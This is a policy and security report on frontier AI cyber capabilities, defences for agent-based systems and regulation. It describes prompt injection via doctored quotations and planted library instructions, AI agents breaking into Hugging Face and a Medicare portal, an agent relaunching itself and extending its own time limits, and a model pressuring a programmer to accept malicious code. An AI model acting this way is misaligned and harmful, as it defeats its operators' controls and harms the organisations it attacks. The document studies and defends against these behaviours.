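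If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, a downloadable equivalent will appear between March and June 2027. The NCSC says only that such a model will probably arrive during 2027. That is wiser than naming a month, because the delay estimate comes from a handful of models and one hard-to-copy advance could lengthen the delay. Either way, replacing an old server in 2028 would be too late for the pump company.

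### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find one and then turn it into a working attack. Experts often treat these as one skill. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the AI model Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The paper takes the model's announcement as a sign that an era in which AI can do both by itself is accelerating. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

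For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% intervals, three to thirteen months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5, overlap, so the gap between the models could be smaller than it looks. Results on AISI's cyber ranges are consistent with the index, although each model had only ten attempts.

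Some of the underlying numbers are uncertain. Several come from the developers themselves, and one of the tests on which Mythos gained most is Anthropic's own. Epoch AI also had to guess how many of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, can be exploited in the way the test requires. It assumed 65%, which was probably too low, because OpenAI's later figures imply that models have solved 78% of OpenAI's version of the test at least once. But Epoch AI had checked that any figure from 50% upwards gave much the same result.

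Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics accused of alarmism, put the odds that they were right at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Epoch AI found two reasons why careful people had seen no difference between the models. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April. Other tests had become too easy. If a few faulty questions limit the best possible score to 95%, two models that score 94% and 95% may still differ greatly in ability.

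#### More flaws, but also more money

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 prominent organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

Either a better model or a larger budget could explain this increase. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for the project, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. This evidence is weaker if someone pointed the models to the relevant code, because searching a whole program is much harder.

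Companies in the project were impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said leading models had done a year's security testing in under three weeks. But at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to any "higher or more advanced degree" than they had.

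Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos probably helped most by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of work. For example, if a software company needs two hours to check each report, confirming 20 flaws takes 400 hours when one report in ten is correct, but 80 hours when half are.

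### Apparent and real conflicts

On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that developers were finding and fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the same news site reported the NCSC's statement that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It appears that either the experts missed two months of attacks or the agency changed its mind.

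But the two statements are about different quantities. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks in both August and October, but used agents for 20 in August and 100 in October, AI-assisted attacks would have risen fivefold while the total stayed the same. This reading fits the NCSC's other remarks that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their agents used tools a typical attacker already had. The total may have risen as well, since the agency also found that AI was increasing the scale of attacks and reducing their cost, but an outsider would need both counts to tell.

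Anthropic described Mythos as a leap in finding flaws as well as in exploiting them, but curl's maintainer saw no such advance over earlier tools. Both were assessing the same skill in the same model, so neither the date nor the definition explains the disagreement. Part of it may come from curl itself, which people and machines had searched so often that even an excellent tool would find little. That would explain the model's result at curl, but would not show that it was a leap elsewhere. Testing that would require giving Mythos and an older model the same unsearched code and the same budget. Mythos should find many more real flaws than the older model if Anthropic is right, and nearly the same number if the maintainer's experience is typical.

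#### What each group can see

Differences in access explain some of the remaining disagreement. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before its release, but tests on a practice network can't show which criminals would use such a model. The NCSC receives reports from victims and intelligence from secret sources, which readers have to take on trust. Epoch AI relied mostly on public evidence, so others can check its reasoning, but it could not rerun Mythos Preview on every test. Bengio's group could draw on a much wider body of research but was slower. Its finding that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack came nine months before Google's November account of exploit_agent.

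Agreement between these groups therefore needs to be examined as carefully as disagreement. The NCSC helped design Zero Energy and then based its December warning on the result, so treating the test and the warning as independent findings would count the same evidence twice.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so greater ability alone doesn't decide who benefits. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts in the United States, warns that AI could change the balance between them in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure". AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reports that Bengio's group is also uncertain about the balance, although AI agents could find 77% of real flaws in controlled settings. A high detection rate helps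 whoever searches first and can act on the results.

#### The case for defenders

Defenders can search their software for flaws before they release it. They know which parts matter most and have the source code, whereas an attacker may have only the finished program. They can also run many searches at the same time, and after they repair a flaw, no attacker can exploit it. The curl case is encouraging because an attacker with Mythos would presumably have found little more than the one minor flaw.

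Early access can give defenders a further lead. Project Glasswing let large companies use Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it from the public. Results were visible by autumn, when Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes how AI could also help strengthen existing systems and detect intruders, and describes "game-changing improvements" as possible.

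#### The case for attackers

Horne expects more attacks because AI can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. A patch protects only those who install it, and many factories and hospitals run equipment whose maker no longer issues patches, or which they can't switch off to install one. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, the NCSC expects that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in such old technology at scale by 2028.

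Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon began with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that, in essence, attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. At the pump company, for example, an attacker whose agent crashes a server loses an hour, while the company loses a day's output if its defensive agent wrongly shuts down the production line. The company will therefore want a person to approve the agent's decisions, and that person may be asleep when a decision is needed.

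Chismon's argument is about how organisations behave, which model benchmarks can't measure. It also depends on companies' current reluctance to let defensive agents act alone. If companies come to trust these agents with simple steps, such as isolating one laptop, the attackers' advantage will shrink.

#### How the same repair helps one company and harms another

Both arguments can be right about different companies. Attackers can work backwards from a published repair, as exploit_agent does, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a supplier publishes 10 repairs a month, each for one flaw, and the pump company installs each one after 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn a repair into a working attack, each flaw leaves the company exposed for 10 days, so a month's repairs add up to 100 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately.

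Now suppose AI shortens the attackers' work to one day and helps the supplier find 36 flaws a month, in line with the increase Epoch AI saw in May. Each flaw then leaves the company exposed for 29 days, for a total of 1,044 days, more than ten times the earlier figure. A competitor that installs every repair within a day has no such exposure in either case, and it removes 36 flaws a month instead of 10. Most flaws never attract an attacker, so the real change in risk would be smaller. But the example shows how defenders' success in finding flaws can leave slow organisations worse off.

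This is why the NCSC now wants organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours, and to disconnect those they can't repair. Epoch AI similarly concluded from the public evidence that if abilities like those of Mythos become widely available, only much faster repairs will prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

The balance may also change with time. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the official advice in Northern Ireland, predicts that AI will help attackers in the near term but has strong potential to improve defences later. This is plausible because old systems are eventually retired and developers can use AI to search new software for vulnerabilities before release. But nobody has convincingly estimated how long the near term will last, and equipment such as hospital scanners can stay in service for ten years.

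Governments have issued warnings despite the uncertainty. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises a joint statement of 22 June in which the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States said advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, calls for urgent action on national security grounds. These positions don't contradict the National Academies' doubts about measurement. Faster repairs are useful whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, so an organisation can start on them before the experts agree.

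### Agents as targets

The tests behind these assessments mostly pit a model against ordinary technology. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index use browsers, operating systems, websites and digital contracts, and Zero Energy is a company network. Success in these tests never depends on misleading one agent so that it misdirects another.

Experts recognise AI systems as targets. In its previous assessment, from 2025, the NCSC judged that the growing use of AI across the country's technology almost certainly gave attackers more to target. The National Academies distinguish between AI used in the attack, in the defence and in the system under attack, and allow for combinations, such as a fraudster's agent deceiving the pump company's purchasing agent. Recognising that such attacks are possible does not establish how often they will succeed.

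These assessments can therefore help the pump company decide how quickly to repair its web server, but they help no more with doctored quotations than the incident reports do. The tests measure only how well a model hacks, which is a poor guide to how easily it falls for a false instruction. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. If it also gave the simulated company a few working agents with access to email and money, the same runs could show whether an attacking model targets them.

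## Choosing safeguards for an organisation that runs agents

The pump company has to protect its purchasing system before anybody can tell it how often a doctored quotation would succeed. The fullest official advice is the joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

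- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when somebody steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up, such as software that checks an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted, and agents that an attacker misleads.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, which let one fault spread.
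- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which decision caused the harm.

A doctored quotation that leads to a payment falls under at least three of these categories, so they work better as a checklist than as a way of counting risks. The guidance makes more than a hundred recommendations, without ranking them or estimating what they cost. Its conclusion offers a way to choose among them, which is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. If a supplier offers the pump company 3% off for payment in advance, an agent following this advice should forgo the discount and pay on delivery, because the company can refuse a delivery more easily than it can recover money.

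Yang and colleagues offer five questions for assessing a single safeguard more closely: which attack route it blocks, what it can monitor, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what it can repair if an attack gets through. A vendor who promises that a product "stops prompt injection" has answered only part of one of these questions.

### Whether to use an agent

The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. It also suggests considering other solutions, including dropping a task that has little value. By that standard the pump company's payment agent is hard to justify. An ordinary program can pay an invoice that matches an order, a delivery note and an approved bank account, and persuasive text won't change what it does. An agent is more useful for reading quotations, which arrive in many formats. Replacing the payment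 agent removes one weak point, but the company would still have to check orders, because the program would pay for one that a misled agent had placed.

The guidance leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* asking how widely a harm could spread, how quickly, whether it would set off other failures and whether anyone could reverse it. A bad shortlist of suppliers is low risk on all four counts because the purchasing manager can discard it, but a bad payment may be irreversible within minutes.

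For tasks that pass, the agencies recommend starting with little autonomy and adding more as evidence accumulates. For example, the purchasing agent might draft orders for three months while a person places them. Even if none of 100 drafts contains a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and if no one attacked the agent during that time, its record is not evidence that it can resist attacks. The agencies also say that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably, which is a good reason to limit the damage an agent can do, however well it has performed.

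### Which agents may join

According to the guidance, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to all others. It should also regularly check the registry against the agents that are running. At the pump company, this check might reveal a helper that another agent created, or a trial version that somebody forgot to switch off. The agencies want a similar registry for tools and other components from outside firms.

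The company cannot register every supplier's agent, but it doesn't have to let those agents join its system. A supplier's agent can submit a quotation through a form without gaining access to the shared notes or a vote. A system that is closed except for this form is easier to defend than an open one.

Admission matters even more if the agents vote. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes a rule for combining answers when some agents may be hostile. Several agents do the same subtask, and software picks the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others. In the paper's tests, the rule withstood every attack tried, and without an attack it was about as useful as existing rules. But it relies on most of the agents in each group being honest, which only the company's admission policy can ensure. It also multiplies the cost of each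 subtask by the number of agents doing it.

The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The pump company runs all its agents on one model, so it would do better to get the second approval from a different model, or from a simple program that checks the order against the budget.

### What each agent may do

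Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do rather than what it thinks. Companies already treat employees this way. An analyst may understand the company's finances and still have no authority to approve a large payment. Kahn (2026) reports similar advice from cyber security experts in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. They want companies to treat agents like potentially rogue employees and rely on permissions, access controls and live network monitoring.

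Unlike an employee, an agent isn't accountable for what it does, as Reid and colleagues point out. The company therefore has to name a person who answers for each agent.

Limits on an agent should be enforced from outside it. The AI Scientist, for example, a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, had few restrictions on the code it could run. In one run it kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nobody was attacking the system, and its designers had not foreseen any of this. Fixed caps on processes, storage and time that the agent could not edit would have contained all three problems.

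The agencies recommend assigning reading, coordinating and acting to separate agents, and forbidding any agent to change its own privileges. They describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to a company's files. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. An agent without permission to change the logs would only have installed the update.

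The pump company could apply the same idea to its search agent, which reads quotations from strangers. The agent would fill in a form with the supplier's number, the part, the price, the quantity and the delivery date instead of writing a report in sentences. Ordinary software would reject anything else. The form would then have no field for a planted instruction, although a supplier could still lie about the price. The company would also lose useful information, such as a remark that the supplier's factory closes in August, unless a person read the original.

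### How permissions pass between agents

The guidance recommends short-lived credentials and a central permission service that checks every request. Suppose the pump company keeps its payment agent and adopts both. When the orchestrator needs to pay for an order, it sends a request to the permission service, which confirms that the order exists, that the supplier's bank account is on an approved list and that the amount is within the limit. The service then issues a permission that only the payment agent can use, only for that payment and only within fifteen minutes. The table applies Yang and colleagues' five questions to this arrangement.

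| Question | Answer for the pump company |
|---|---|
| What does it block? | Impostors, payments by the search agent, and stolen permissions that have expired. It does not block a bad order that meets all the rules. |
| What can it see? | Which agent is asking, the amount, the account and the order number. It cannot see that the order began with a doctored quotation unless that information travels with the request. |
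| What can it change? | It can refuse or narrow a request before the money moves. Afterwards it can only refuse the next one. |
| What must it trust? | The service itself, the approved list of accounts and everyone who can edit that list. |
| What can it repair? | Almost nothing. It cannot recover a payment or remove a false note from the supplier file. |

Expiring permissions are useful mainly because they cap losses, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that they do so even when the owner is slow to revoke them. If a thief steals a permission that lets the payment agent spend $50,000 in a week, and nobody notices until Friday, the whole $50,000 may be gone. A permission for one payment of $4,000 exposes at most $4,000. But an attacker who misleads the orchestrator doesn't need to steal a permission, because the orchestrator will request a new one for each payment. Ten such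 payments come to $40,000, so the company also needs a weekly limit.

The arrangement also fails if the payment agent can reach the money another way. For example, if it still has an old password for the bank's website, it can pay without asking the permission service. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, blocking one step does not close every route to the same harm. An assessor should therefore list every way an agent could make a payment and check that each goes through the service.

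Short-lived permissions also cause problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an agent that acts under delegated authority, loses contact with the tool, and retries after that authority has expired. The system then has to decide whether the retry is the original authorised action or a new, unauthorised one. The survey also covers a proposal that when a parent agent stops, the permissions of any helper agents it created expire within a fixed time. Without such a rule, helpers could keep buying motors after the company had shut down their parent agent.

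Cancelling a permission early is harder than letting it expire. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) explains that agents can check some kinds of permission without contacting anyone, which is convenient but means they may not learn of a cancellation. An online check solves this but makes every agent depend on one service.

### What to record

Under the guidance, organisations should record all exchanges between agents, every use of a tool, every change of privileges and the full chain of delegations. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and any request to delete log entries should wait for human approval. Agent software may not work this way by default. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the March 2026 code of OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, and found that it kept its logs in a folder where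 a compromised agent could overwrite them.

Even well-resourced companies lose records. Kahn reports that OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of its agents' activity logs. Losing a random tenth would make little difference to a count of messages, but if the missing logs covered the moment the behaviour began, investigators might never learn how it started.

For each payment, the pump company should be able to find the original quotation, every agent that handled the request, the permission each agent used and the person who gave approval. To do this, it must log edits to the supplier notes as well as messages. The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. A diverted payment may come to light only when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, perhaps sixty days later, and by then the relevant entries would be gone from a log kept for only thirty days. But keeping more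 records increases the risk of theft, because the logs will contain the company's ceiling prices.

Logs help investigators after an attack, while live monitoring may let the company stop one in progress. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, with alerts that can pause an agent. They treat monitoring as one layer among several, which is sensible because an overnight alert achieves nothing unless a person or a program can act on it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* observes that current audit logs are designed for investigators. A manager who has five minutes to stop a payment needs something much shorter, such as a notice showing the amount, the account and the origin of the order, with a button to cancel the payment.

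### How to undo damage

Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. *Always-On Agents* reports that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed (6%) offer any way to roll back what an agent has done. The survey found the least work on undoing actions that an agent took under somebody else's authority, which is what the pump company would need to do after a fraudulent payment.

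A company can restore its own records from a backup if it knows which ones the attack affected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that measures of recovery cover only the affected copies that somebody has found. If a false claim about a supplier has spread to twelve places and the company finds and corrects nine, it will report a full recovery even though a quarter of the copies remain.

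Restoring a copy cannot bring back a payment or unsend an email. For these the company needs a second action that offsets the first. Software engineers developed a method for this decades ago called the saga pattern, in which each step of a process has a planned counter-step. The pump company can cancel a reservation, cancel an order or request a refund, and each is harder than the one before because it depends more on the supplier's goodwill. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes attaching the remedy to the permission. A permission to order 350 motors would include the instructions and authority to cancel the order, so that no agent has to improvise when something goes wrong. This is an attractive idea, but it doesn't help when no remedy exists, for example when the money has gone to a thief who won't return it.

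Repairs can also cause new damage. If the payment agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it, a second attempt may pay the supplier twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent find out what happened before it acts again. It also warns about restoring an agent to an earlier state. The restored agent may not know what it did after that point, and it may word its next request slightly differently, so that the bank treats a repeat as a new payment. Meanwhile, the other agents may be working from newer information. The company should therefore keep its list of completed payments outside any agent's memory and make the payment software check it.

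An action is easier to stop before it leaves the company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. The pump company could hold every first payment to a new bank account for 24 hours. New suppliers would be paid a day later, but the purchasing manager would have a day to catch and cancel a fraudulent payment. This short delay is an example of the agencies' preference for reversibility over efficiency.

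### Agents that defend the company

Organisations also use agents for protection, for example to check outside software before installing it, but instructions hidden in that software can turn the agent against its user. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute planted instructions in a software library and asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess its security. The agents, working in modes that let them approve their own commands, ran the researchers' program on the user's computer. The finding, "Friendly Fire", appeared in July in the institute's *Double Agents* (2026). According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, the same attack worked unchanged on four models from the two companies, neither of which had commented by the time of publication.

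The AI Now Institute argues that nobody should use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data and developers cannot fix this within the model. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted material and can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and against any agent whose output informs security decisions or enters an automated process that does not clean it first. It doesn't accept human oversight as a remedy, because people who work under pressure and see many approval requests stop examining them.

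The pump company's original design breaks this rule because its agents read strangers' quotations and also have access to the bank. A design that uses a fixed form and a conventional payment program comes much closer to following it.

Friendly Fire is strong evidence that an agent should not examine suspicious software on a computer that holds passwords or company files. However, it gives no success rate and doesn't show that every defensive use is unsafe. An agent could examine the library on an isolated machine with nothing on it to steal. The agent might still be misled into reporting that harmful software is safe, which is why the institute objects to using its output for security decisions. How much that matters depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have installed the library without any review, an unreliable review does harm only if it makes people less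 careful.

The case for automated defence is based on speed and scale. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first, because they can find a flaw and write an attack in a few quick steps, while defenders have to coordinate repairs across many systems and teams. They argue that organisations without AI-enabled defences would leave critical infrastructure exposed to more automated attacks than people can handle. They also say that organisations must secure the AI systems themselves, so they share part of the AI Now Institute's concern.

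Industry makes the argument more forcefully. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that a letter OpenAI and Anthropic backed in August describes a "defenders' window" in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Both companies sell the models that defenders would use. Hugging Face's experience is better evidence, because a model cut its analysis of the July break-in from days to hours. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration that Hugging Face could not use leading American models for this analysis led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

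After that break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a position between the two. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but recommended starting with lower-risk uses, requiring approval for high-impact actions and making sure people can reverse what an agent does. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) adds that AI should strengthen existing security practices, not replace them.

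This position is the most useful for the pump company, which has nobody on duty at weekends. The company could let an agent disconnect a laptop that behaves suspiciously, because a person can reconnect it on Monday, but it should not let the agent install software or delete accounts. An attacker might still trick the agent into disconnecting healthy machines, so the company should limit how many it can disconnect without a person's approval and bar it from disconnecting the computers that run the production line.

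### What the safeguards cost

Ge provides some of the few measurements of such safeguards. Ge tested a design that runs agents in isolation, has a second model check whether each action fits the original task, gives agents short-lived permissions and keeps a log that nobody can alter. In a test with 100 samples, the full design stopped 96% of malicious actions and added a median delay of about one second per action. The second model caused nearly all of the delay; the other layers together took 18 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter in an order for motors, but it would add about eight minutes to a task with 500 actions. Ge did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, so the 96% figure may be too high.

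False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than the delay. A version with two judging models in sequence wrongly blocked between 1.9% and 6.7% of harmless actions. Because attacks are rare, even rates this low can make most alarms false. Ge calculates that if 1% of actions were malicious, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best judge that runs on a company's own computers would be correct. At the pump company, attacks would probably be much rarer. If its agents take 10,000 actions a month and one action is malicious, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms. At three minutes each, somebody would spend ten hours a month checking them, and may well approve the malicious action out of habit.

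The company can reduce this burden by choosing which actions need a person. Suppose it places 400 orders a month and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 67 hours. If only 20 orders exceed $5,000 or involve a new bank account, checking those takes less than three and a half hours, and the manager has time to telephone the supplier. The joint guidance says the people who design or run the system must choose these cases, because an agent that decides when to ask for approval can also decide not to. The company accepts some risk on the other 380 orders to save work. An attacker could keep each order below $5,000, so the weekly limit has to cover these orders too.

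Restrictions also reduce the benefit of using agents. Reid and colleagues describe the balance as a basic difficulty, because tight controls make the promised benefits hard to realise and loose ones allow serious harm. The company can at least compare the hours its staff spend on approvals, false alarms and repairs with the hours the agents save. If the agents save 60 hours a month and the safeguards take 50, an ordinary purchasing program may be the better choice.

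Yang and colleagues observe that central controls can give a better view of the whole system while making a failure more damaging. If the pump company's permission service breaks down, no agent can buy anything. If an attacker takes it over, the attacker can authorise any payment that the bank will accept. The company should therefore let very few people administer the service, give no agent the right to change it, and set a separate payment limit with the bank.

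The organisation also has to decide in advance what happens during a breakdown. The agencies recommend that agents stop and hand over to a person, which is safer than letting them continue unchecked but requires somebody who can do the work. Reid and colleagues warn that people who only supervise automated systems lose the skills they would need to step in. The pump company could guard against this by having staff place a few orders by hand every month, although the agents would be faster.

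## Choosing rules for developers and governments

The pump company can limit what its own agents do, but only rules for developers and governments can make a developer test a model before releasing it, or oblige anyone to warn the company that an outside agent has broken into its systems. The table lists eight common recommendations, with the kind of hostile agent each one mainly addresses and its status as of early December 2026.

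| Recommendation | Hostile agents it mainly addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agents together before release | Self-directed, hijacked | Some developers do it by choice |
| Outside evaluation | Self-directed, operated | Voluntary in the US; a declaration in Paris endorses it |
| Incident reporting | Self-directed | Voluntary US practices; an EU duty for serious incidents |
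| Identification of agents | Self-directed, operated | US standards body at work on design principles |
| Technical standards | Hijacked, self-directed | Drafts and voluntary guidance |
| Restricted access to the most capable models | Operated | Developers decide |
| Liability | Self-directed | California's suit against OpenAI is undecided |
| International alerts | All three | A declaration that leaves the mechanism open |

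Hammond and colleagues and Schroeder de Witt, who study interacting agents, want tests and protocols designed for groups of agents. R Street's *The Rise of AI Agents*, from a US think tank that favours limited government, recommends voluntary guidelines for each sector, better technical oversight and good practice by developers and users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to get better at spotting AI risks, adapting policy and handling incidents, but "without overregulating". All four want earlier detection of problems with agents.

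Proposals disagree more sharply over whether rules should be mandatory. R Street's guidelines would be voluntary, whereas *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The AI Now Institute goes further and opposes any use of agents in critical infrastructure.

### Testing agents together

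Hammond and colleagues recommend testing whether models become more dangerous when they interact, for example by colluding or getting round safeguards. Schroeder de Witt argues that such behaviour "cannot be predicted by analyzing individual agents in isolation".

Some experiments support this. Tests of a single agent would have missed both Claude Opus 4.1's lower ethics scores in an organisation and the sabotage among Anthropic's agents on a shared machine. But with a newer model, the gap in ethics scores nearly vanished in most tasks, so the extra tests of agents in groups won't always find a problem.

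These tests also take a lot of agent time. For each model, Anthropic's sabotage experiment ran three agents for up to four hours, 120 times, or up to 1,440 hours of agent time. It covered only groups of identical agents. Ten different models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and no developer can test its model with every agent it might interact with.

A developer can still test how a model behaves with other agents in a few situations that are likely to recur, such as a shared machine, a market and a task in which each agent knows something the others don't. Passing would give a buyer like the pump company more evidence than today's system cards, which contain almost no such tests, but it would not prove that the model is safe with other agents.

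### Outside evaluation

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The framework is meant to cover misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control, but the text does not mention tests of interacting agents. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare.

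Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets outsiders evaluate its systems on its own terms could keep this promise without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The signers also make a firmer commitment to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The effect of that commitment depends on whether each country has such standards.

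The case for outside evaluation rests on findings like those of Wijk and colleagues, who disagreed with OpenAI about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without their work, readers would have had only the company's account. But they worked within limits that OpenAI had set.

Evaluation can also cause harm. During a test by AISI, an outside evaluator, Mythos 5 pressed a real programmer to accept malicious code. Anyone who tests such models needs the same containment and monitoring as the developer, which limits how many organisations can test them. Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, though confidentiality agreements can address most of that concern.

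AI law is further along in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act also sets separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028. An AI agent that buys pump motors would probably not count as high-risk.

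Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Washington, and Politico published it in October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes strong legislation more likely, but it would still need the president's signature.

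### Incident reporting

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a formal notice to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. If an agent broke into the pump company's systems, the company would need a notice that led to a specific repair. Other developers would benefit more from the exchange, because they could look for the same behaviour in their own models.

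The 2025 proposal for an incident regime has three phases. Before a public release, the developer writes a "national security case" for the system. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident. For example, if a developer has claimed that its agents cannot get online during tests, it is an incident when one does, even if nobody is harmed. The developer has 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which can coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, the agency has legal power to obtain the information it needs to find the cause.

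The newest official advice is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write "AI".

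The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, and a footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The definition therefore covers self-directed hostile agents but not operated or hijacked ones. If a doctored quotation led the pump company's agent to pay a thief, that would be a cyber security incident but not a control incident.

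This division makes sense because the remedies differ, but investigators often can't apply it at the start. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police because a person seemed likely to be behind it. A reporting rule that covers only self-directed attacks should therefore let people report first and classify later. The agencies also define near-misses, which would help catch problems early. The first OpenAI agent that tried and failed to get online in May would probably have qualified as one.

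#### The Medicare breach

An Australian case shows what difference such rules might make. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

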